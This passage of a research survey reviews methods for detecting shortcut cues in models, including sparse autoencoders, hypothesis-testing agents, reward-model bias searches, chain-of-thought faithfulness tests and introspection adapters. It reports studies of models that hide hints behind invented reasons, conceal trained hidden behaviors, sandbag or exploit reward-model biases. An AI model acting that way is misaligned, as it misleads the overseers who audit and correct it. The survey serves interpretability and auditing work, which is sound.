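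Another possible reason is *feature absorption*. A feature for words that start with S may respond to only 95% of them because more specific features cover the rest. Similarly, a feature for women might not activate on "actress" if the feature for that word already encodes "female". Someone who removed the general feature would think that gender was gone, although part of it remained.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception. They generally got better at removing spurious correlations as they grew. This advantage appeared in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Matryoshka autoencoders were also slightly worse than some other designs at reconstructing activations.

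### Recent gains

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs very few labels. They worked with images of skin lesions in which half of the benign lesions had a colored bandage next to them, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's final layer. Using 25 labeled images from each of the four groups (benign or malignant, with or without a bandage), they found the features that correlated most with the bandage and set the top 1% to zero, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

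For a ResNet50, the method raised worst-group accuracy (here, accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage) from 33.5% to 74.9%. Two established corrections reached only 20.6% and 27.7% with the same number of labels. The method did almost as well with labels from benign images alone. But the result depended on the network. For AlexNet, an older network, on the Waterbirds images, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, while the two established corrections reached 58.4% and 53.1%. The method also needs labels that mark which images contain the bandage, so it is a way to remove a cue that is already known.

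In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain the two directions an autoencoder learns for each feature, one for detecting the feature in the activations and one for writing it back into the reconstruction. If the writing direction is $d$ and the activation is $2d$, the detector $e$ should return 2, which without a constant term requires $e \cdot d = 1$. Ordinary training does not enforce this, and $e \cdot d$ ends up near zero for many features, which Brzozowski and Chung suspect are meaningless artifacts. Building the constraint into the autoencoder nearly eliminated features that never activate and made autoencoders trained from different random starts more alike.

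It also helped remove spurious correlations, though less consistently. On Pythia-160M, the new autoencoders scored higher than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored slightly lower when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and higher when more were active. The improvement on Gemma is less useful because people have to read the active features, so they usually want few of them.

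### Do the features hold up?

One criticism is that a feature may not keep its meaning outside the data where people found it. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations, but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also give the example of a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could stand for "doctor", which would be a bias, or for "male", which would be fine. Every training sentence fits both readings, so only sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs can show which is right. The 55 features in SHIFT came from similar data, with gender and profession perfectly correlated, but Marks and colleagues interpreted them using a large general text collection in which the two can vary separately.

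The features are also not very reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. They varied the amount of training data and compared each autoencoder with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one autoencoder design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data still reconstructed the activations nearly as well. Two auditors could therefore train similarly accurate autoencoders on the same model and get quite different lists of features.

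Defenders argue that this instability is less serious than it sounds. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur. On this view, different autoencoders represent the same information with different axes. Removing all the features in such a subspace should remove the same information whichever autoencoder is used, although a person reading the features one by one could still miss what they have in common.

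Clean features may also be more stable than messy ones. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared single neurons across image models, language models and the visual cortex of two macaques. In all three settings, neurons with more selective responses were more likely to have a similar neuron in another system, though the pattern was weaker in language models. If this also holds for autoencoder features, auditors could train several autoencoders and start with the features that recur, though these could still be mislabeled.

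Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the broadest criticism in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They argue that a feature can be useful without being part of how the model normally works. Some studies found that autoencoder features make better classifiers than raw activations, but they compared them only with activations at the last word. When other researchers combined raw activations from the whole text, much of the advantage disappeared. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two used different layers.

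Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Suppose $a_1$ tracks the tag but has no effect on the output, while $a_2$ determines the output but is zero on all normal films. Someone copies the component along the direction $(1, 1)$ from a tagged film, with activations $(1, 0)$, to an untagged one, with activations $(0, 0)$. The untagged film now has activations $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its output changes because $a_2$ is no longer zero. The network never uses this route on normal films, so someone could wrongly conclude from the experiment that it uses the tag. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a published counterexample of this kind. Conversely, removing a feature that the network does use can have no effect, because the network has a second route for the same information.

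They also cite work in which autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models, at least in several settings. Some attribution maps had the same problem. A readable feature may reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model learned.

For a cue that people can already name, the survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe for prediction, or a direction in the raw activations for control. It argues for using autoencoders for discovery, because a reusable set of fine-grained features can reveal something that nobody thought to test. This is also the best argument for using them to find shortcuts, since researchers can't fit a probe or a concept vector to a cue they don't suspect. SHIFT supports this argument only in part, because the researchers had chosen the cue. Autoencoder features also helped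 find a habit of writing "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data, which is better evidence because nobody had planted the habit for the method to find.

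## Automated agents that propose and test hypotheses

Most of the methods so far leave the hardest step to people, who have to look at a cluster of maps or read the texts that activate a feature, guess which cue the maps or texts share, and design an edit to test the guess. Language models can now do much of this work as *agents*, meaning that they can run code and see the results. An agent proposes a cue, makes inputs with and without it, records how the examined model responds, and uses the results to choose its next guess. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presented MAIA, an early agent of this kind for image models.

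Agents can also use tools that examine a model's internals. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fits a probe for gender, derives a direction from it, and changes the activations along that direction to test whether the model uses it. The agents below only compare inputs with outputs. According to the survey, such agents do not explain a model's internal mechanisms, but their descriptions can still be valuable if they predict its behavior on new inputs.

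### SAIA and the suit detector

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that builds on MAIA. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to plan experiments and write the code for them. The code can run the examined model on any image, fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate images from a description, edit existing images, and summarize what several images have in common.

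In a poster on this work, Li and colleagues show how SAIA examined a model that detects suits. SAIA began with the top-scoring photographs, three of which scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75. It first tested whether the model relied on black suits, but example images of these scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. It then tested corporate settings, for which the images scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and concluded that the model relied on those settings.

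SAIA then checks its conclusion on new images, whereas MAIA would have stopped. A separate language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty images contain a suit, but only the first ten have a corporate setting. An image generator generates the images, and the detector scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion and stops. In this case, some of the corporate images scored low and some of the others scored high.

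SAIA therefore looked for another explanation. Suits seen at a 45-degree angle scored 0.65, 0.63 and 0.35, so the angle did not explain the scores either. SAIA then compared men and women in suits, and the results suggested that gender affected the score. In the next check, the images that SAIA predicted would score high showed men in suits. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the others scored between 0.17 and 0.27. SAIA concluded that the detector relied on the wearer being male, and stopped.

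Most SAIA runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches the limit of ten, SAIA returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behavior. Ten rounds cost about $3.

### A benchmark of 130 models

The suit detector belongs to a benchmark of 130 models that Li and colleagues built to have known dependencies. There are 18 kinds: five colors, two materials, six settings, the age or gender of a person in the picture (four kinds), and the object's state, such as whether a kite is flying. If $O(x)$ is an ordinary detector's score for the object in image $x$, the benchmark model's score is

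$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present,} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a suit that the ordinary detector scores at 0.8 keeps that score on a man and drops to 0.08 on a woman. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the woman's score drops to 0.4. Images without the object get a random score below 0.1.

Li and colleagues measured how well each method's descriptions predicted whether new images would score high or low. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and ended up more accurate than those of an agent with the same tools but no self-check, even when that agent was given ten independent runs and only the best was counted. This measure favors SAIA somewhat, because SAIA keeps revising its conclusion until it passes a very similar test. In another comparison, a language model was given the true dependency and asked which of two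 descriptions was closer to it. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on which method SAIA was compared with, where 50% would be a tie.

The self-check made a larger difference when there were two cues to find. In five models that required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four, and the agent without the self-check never did. In five others, where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one and the other agent in none. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute that works. It can also report a criterion that is close to the real one but not the same. For a detector that preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, it reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings.

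Each of these models combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, usually from a description in words, so its dependency is built in rather than learned. Every dependency therefore has a short verbal description, as do SAIA's guesses. A trained network might rely on a scanner's noise, or on many weak cues together, and the benchmark cannot show whether SAIA would find those dependencies. AuditBench, by contrast, uses language models trained to have hidden behaviors.

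### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models that they had not altered. For CLIP, the score is the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a teacher". For YOLOv8, an object detector trained here for driving scenes, it is the detection score. The table gives average scores for images with and without the attribute that SAIA reported:

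| Model and target | Reported attribute | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen at 45 degrees or from behind | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences were in the same direction on real photographs as on generated ones, but their sizes changed a lot. The gap for teachers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, while the gap for pedestrians doubled.

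The pedestrian result matters most for safety, since people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But it's unclear whether the crosswalk itself is the cue. The researchers selected the real photographs instead of editing them, so people on crosswalks may also have been closer to the camera or easier to see. The poster describes the finding as a reliance on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which combines the pose with the place. Erasing the crosswalk from a photograph and leaving the pedestrian unchanged would separate the effect of the crosswalk from that of the pose.

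### Candidate cues written as code

For text, *UNMASK* replaces the free-form investigation with a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI's premise and hypothesis pairs, then applied the method to them. They chose these models because previous work had established which cues each one uses.

First, GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern both in words and as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The code can check thousands of texts for a pattern without a language model judging each one. From 5,000 examples, GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing near-duplicates left 395, checking and repairing the code left 301, and merging patterns that were similar and matched mostly the same examples left 172.

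UNMASK next measures how each pattern relates to the labels, using the *odds ratio*. Suppose 100 pairs contain a negation and 60 of them are contradictions. The odds of contradiction are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 300 of the 900 pairs without a negation are contradictions, the odds for those pairs are 0.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.5, or 3. UNMASK keeps patterns with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 that are statistically significant both in the data used to find them and in a separate part of the dataset. It then ranks them by odds ratio, how often they occur with the label, and how reliably they predict it. The top ten were used to test the models.

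To test a cue, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove it without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and a model from a different developer, Qwen3-32B, works out the label without being told what it should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The classifier uses the cue, by UNMASK's criterion, if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. The table shows five of them:

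| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in both sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
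| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

According to the test, the cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model used. *UNMASK* presents it as a strong correlation that the models ignore, but the evidence is weak. Removing the cue lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negations did. The drop was not significant because there were only 27 usable pairs, and the paper estimates that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

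A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 preserved the label and 98 removed the cue. However, GPT-4o often removes several cues from a text at once, so each measured change is an upper limit on the effect of that cue alone.

In film reviews, UNMASK found that words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 patterns UNMASK could test passed. This is reassuring, although the model can rely on other words when a review still expresses the same opinion. For online comments labeled for toxicity, all ten cues passed for both models. Six contained terms for groups such as Muslims or Black people, and UNMASK found these without labels for the groups that comments mention. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect. They are a fair reason to call a comment toxic, so a cue that passes the test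 may still be sound.

The researchers also used the toxicity cues to divide the training data into groups and retrain BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labeled groups. Accuracy for the worst group was 65.1% when a language model proposed the cues without statistical validation, and 68.2% when the cues came from single-word statistics and went through the same validation. This suggests that both the proposals and the validation contributed.

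UNMASK also applies its discovery steps to RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. Answer length predicted the label even in a part of the benchmark designed to be neutral. In other parts, headings predicted the label for factual questions, and an instructional opening predicted it for math. Apologetic refusals in the safety part had an odds ratio of 161, though refusing can be the right answer to a dangerous request. The paper describes these patterns as known reward-model biases, but it did not test a reward model here, so the findings are only about the benchmark.

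### Counterfactual feedback for reward models

Agents can test reward models by rewriting answers and comparing the scores. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose biases and refine them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading openly available reward model, often wrongly favored answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models that judge answers. It adds known biases to the answers, prompts the judge to explain its mistakes, and uses another model to look for new biases in those explanations.

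These searches use test results to improve the next guess about the same model. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) also uses them to train a model, the *explainer*, to make better guesses about new answers. The explainer receives a question and two answers, and lists behaviors that might explain why the reward model scored one answer higher. It first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o, which may sound plausible without being true of the reward model.

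The feedback comes from two edits for each proposed behavior. A language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Requiring both results makes it less likely that a behavior passes by chance. If edits involving an irrelevant behavior were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two results were independent, the behavior would pass one test half the time and both a quarter of the time. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that did not.

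For one reward model, FsfairX, and an explainer with 4 billion parameters, the success rates on new answers were:

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

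With feedback, a small model gave better explanations than the much larger model that had taught it, but more than half of its explanations failed at least one of the two tests. Results were similar for two other reward models, with 38% to 45% of explanations passing both tests.

Even a successful edit may change more than the proposed behavior. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed behavior was to answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also made the answer more clearly correct. The opposite edit, which lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75, is better evidence because it mainly moved a correct statement from the start of an answer to a later sentence.

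Most of the behaviors the explainer finds are not necessarily biases, since a reward model should favor direct and correct answers. He et al. therefore used another language model to pick out behaviors that seemed unrelated to quality. From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they obtained six candidate biases. These included familiar ones, such as padding and polished language, and more specific ones, such as repeating details from the question, mentioning uses nobody asked about, and adding a precise-looking range of uncertainty.

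They then added these behaviors to rejected answers in the training data and trained the reward model further, so that it would learn to prefer the better answer anyway. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases.

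### Missing guesses, unsuitable images and confirmation bias

An agent can only test the cues it proposes. UNMASK's candidates must be expressible as code, which rules out cues such as topic and style. In RewardBench2's section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates survived, and *UNMASK* acknowledges that either there were no surface cues or the code could not express them. SAIA can propose any cue it can put into words, but its guesses depend on the associations its language model has learned. It did worse when the researchers reversed common associations, for example with a tie detector that responded more strongly to women. For an X-ray network, a language model trained on text about medical shortcuts would probably suggest hospital tags and rulers more readily than inverted colors or scanner noise.

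The agent also needs suitable test inputs. Li and colleagues found that their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. SAIA can often work around such problems, for instance by editing a real photograph. When the researchers made the generator ignore SAIA's instructions in half of its calls, SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials. An artificial X-ray that looks right but lacks the fine texture of a real one would be harder to recognize as a bad test than an unrelated picture. Li and colleagues warn that SAIA may be less reliable for rare or unusual subjects.

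A biased image generator can make an agent's wrong guess appear correct. Suppose a suit detector gives 0.7 to men and 0.2 to women, regardless of the setting, and the agent suspects that it responds to offices. If the generator produces nine men and one woman in the office pictures, but four men and six women elsewhere, the average scores are 0.65 and 0.40, which wrongly supports the agent's guess. SAIA's self-check uses new images, but these may have the same imbalance if they come from the same generator. The agent's guess doesn't affect how the detector scores a picture, but the agent does choose which pictures to test. Using equal numbers of men and women in each setting would expose the error, but the agent would have to think of controlling for gender.

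## Asking a language model what rule it follows

Unlike the bone-age network, a language model can respond when someone asks why it gave an answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If these reports were reliable, people would not have to guess which cue a model uses before testing for it.

A model's ability to state a rule it learned in training, which appears nowhere in the prompt, is easy to confuse with its ability to mention a cue in the prompt, such as a user's opinion, that changed its answer.

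### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. Experiments usually test whether this text is *faithful* in the narrow sense of mentioning a cue that changed the answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives a typical example. Asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, a model correctly answers "Mississippian". The researchers then add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. If the model switches to Hohokam, a second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it admits the professor's influence. Questions where the answer stays the same don't count. In one faithful response, the model reasoned that Mississippian seemed to fit best but it should respect the professor's choice. In an unfaithful one, it simply associated the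 Hohokam with temple mounds.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Hints swayed the answers of models such as GPT-3.5, but the models' reasoning contained other justifications and no mention of the hints.

Reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, more often acknowledge what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the correct answers in a few examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question, the three reasoning models acknowledged following it 17% to 35% of the time. When the user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any responses gave the objection as the reason for switching.

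Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers by chance, while the hints typically changed 10% to 30%. Some switches therefore had nothing to do with the hint, so even perfectly faithful reasoning would score somewhat below 100%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered, and so did the method of judging the reasoning:

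| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion is so large because the keyword method accepts any mention of what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

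The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints varied between tests. It was 59% for the professor's opinion in Chua and Evans's test and 74.8% across hints in Young's. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. A single percentage is therefore a poor summary of how far to trust a model's reasoning.

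Hints are also mentioned more often in models' reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning from Young's models but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern. Of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, 55.4% had the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer. Some companies do not publish their models' raw reasoning, so their users would miss most of these acknowledgments.

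### Cues that nobody states outright

A sentence about a professor is among the easiest cues for a model to mention. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested less obvious ones. The models discussed questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and had access to a cue about whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue was either a short summary that stated the preference or material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a lookup.

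Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share of all answers with unrecorded influence is

$$U = F(1 - V).$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, $U$ is 0.2.

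All 15 models recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the preference or when the cue came from a tool. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this difference in seven models. In four of those, the difference narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from user messages became more common.

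These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to find shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning. A cue the model learned from its training data is likely to resemble the browser history more than the professor, because it is not stated in the prompt.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Access to the reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages and did not detectably raise it for cues from tools, so GPT-5.6-Luna relied mostly on the answers themselves.

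### Reasons given afterwards

People can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. For a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the sentence might be that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name. Each of the three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without the insertion, but in only 7% to 44% of lists with it.

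The researchers then asked why the item was missing. One model replied that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. The table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason, both for plausible reasons like the one above and for extreme ones, such as hatred of humans:

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
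| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The difference between the columns suggests that the models were less likely to give a reason that would reflect badly on them. However, a sentence that someone else inserted into the reasoning is an unusual cause, and a model may describe its ordinary reasons more accurately.

Models disclose more when asked more specific questions. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint about the user's preferred answer in 43.6% of cases, but when asked whether they had seen the hint, they answered yes in 89.1%. An investigator must already know about the hint to ask this question, and a yes does not show that the model used it.

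### Stating a rule learned in training

A rule learned in training is harder for a model to report because the model cannot find it in the prompt. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found that language models can sometimes state a classification rule they have learned.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether models can also describe their broader habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing a risky gamble over a smaller certain reward, without training them to describe it. When asked, the models trained on risky choices could sometimes say they preferred risk. Betley and colleagues called this *behavioral self-awareness*.

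*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with a very small change to a single layer. The models described themselves correctly in 100% of responses about risky choices and 85% of those about writing insecure code. In a game where the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, the rates were 66% for one word and 56% for another.

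Some of the questions were easy because they named the relevant trait and had only two possible answers, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. A constant push toward risk could change both the choices and the self-description without the model examining its own choices. Many shortcuts, by contrast, affect the output only when a particular cue is present, and the model would have to name that cue to report the shortcut.

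### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their learned behaviors. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a behavior they had chosen. One copy downplays fire risks, another introduces errors only when a user wants spelling fixed, and a third always chooses the cheapest home.

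They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fits onto every copy. With the adapter attached, each copy should describe its own behavior in response to a general question, such as whether it has any unusual tendencies. If $M$ stands for the original model, $\Delta_i$ for the changes that gave copy $i$ its behavior and $A$ for the adapter, training minimizes the average of

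$$-\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_i$ the correct description. The adapter is the same for every copy and a general question gives nothing away, so it can beat guessing only by making use of $\Delta_i$.

A second round of training discourages made-up reports. A language model scores sample reports from 1 to 10 for accuracy, and the training favors reports that score at least 7 over those that score at least two points lower.

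A language model evaluates the finished adapter by comparing the adapter's reports with the true behavior. The wording can differ, but the specific kind of behavior has to match. For example, "I sandbag on math problems" is close enough for a model that deliberately does badly at number theory, but "I sometimes communicate poorly" is too vague for one that writes overly long answers.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors they were trained not to disclose. An agent that could chat with each model and use the adapter identified the behavior in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This measure is generous because the agent had ten guesses per model. The adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models.

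Another test used a model trained to exploit dozens of reward-model biases. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such behaviors, compared with 2 without it. It never stated the goal behind all of them, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor would still have had to infer that goal from the reported behaviors.

The adapter is also better at reporting recent changes than behaviors the model already had. In two cases where Shenoy and colleagues added a behavior after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of reports described it. When the model already had the behavior before they trained the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. This seriously limits the adapter's use for finding shortcuts, which a model may have learned in its original training.

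False reports are the other main problem. The adapter often reports behaviors from its own training set in models that do not have them, especially in the original model. In one test, some form of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of its reports on two models that underperform on purpose and in 15.8% of its reports on comparison models that do not. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose and these rates held in general, a single such report would raise the probability that a model does so from 10% to about 19%. The comparison models all had other hidden behaviors, so it is unclear how often the adapter would make false reports about an ordinary model.

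### Side effects that nobody planted

Outside such experiments, nobody chooses the behavior in advance. A company may fine-tune a model on customer-support chats and unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of two models. It compares how readily each version and its original model complied with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories.

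They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. One adapter was of the standard kind. The other, called DAIA, processes the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original model's activations. The table shows how often each method got the direction right:

| Test | Model | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
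| New versions, known categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Known versions, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New versions, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Models can therefore report on more than planted behaviors, but not very reliably. On new versions and new categories, DAIA scored 7.9 percentage points higher on Qwen, and 0.9 higher on Gemma, than a baseline that always gives the most common label. A probe that reads the model's activations often did about as well as the adapters, though Yoshida and colleagues point out that a probe cannot describe the change in words. Written reports from models with an adapter scored higher than those from models without one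 in all six combinations of test and model.

### Accurate decisions before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters, and tracked its decisions and self-reports during training. Each character has a weight for each of five attributes, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and the price of a washing machine. The weights $p$ are random, so the model cannot guess them from common sense, and the training examples show only pairs of products and the right choice.

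The researchers inferred the model's weights, $\hat p$, from its choices, and in separate conversations asked it to state the weights it used, $\tilde p$. The correlation between $\hat p$ and $p$ measures how well the model learned the task, and the correlation between $\hat p$ and $\tilde p$ measures how faithful its reports are. These correlations were 0.82 and 0.25 in an early version of the model. In a later version they were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included self-reports. A developer who asked the early version what rules it followed would have received poor descriptions of rules it was already applying well.

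The sudden improvement may not be general. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices about as well but did not develop accurate reports in the same way, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model reported accurately without the delay. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. They attribute the delay to the learned preferences moving to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use them.

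This suggested a test that does not depend on the report's content. If a report is genuine, the same parts of the network should matter for deciding and for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues scored each part's importance for each task and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores. For example, if three parts have importance $(3, 0, 1)$ for deciding and $(3, 1, 0)$ for reporting, the similarity is 0.9. If their importance for reporting is instead $(0, 3, 1)$, the similarity is 0.1.

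They compared 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others. The two groups overlapped, so the test cannot show whether a particular model's report is genuine. Also, all the faithful models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so another difference between the versions might explain part of the gap.

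### Checking a report by editing the prompt

The great advantage of a self-report is that it can reveal a cue nobody suspected. But a model can produce a fluent explanation as easily when it is false as when it is true. It is therefore best to treat a self-report, like an agent's guess, as a hypothesis to test with an edit.

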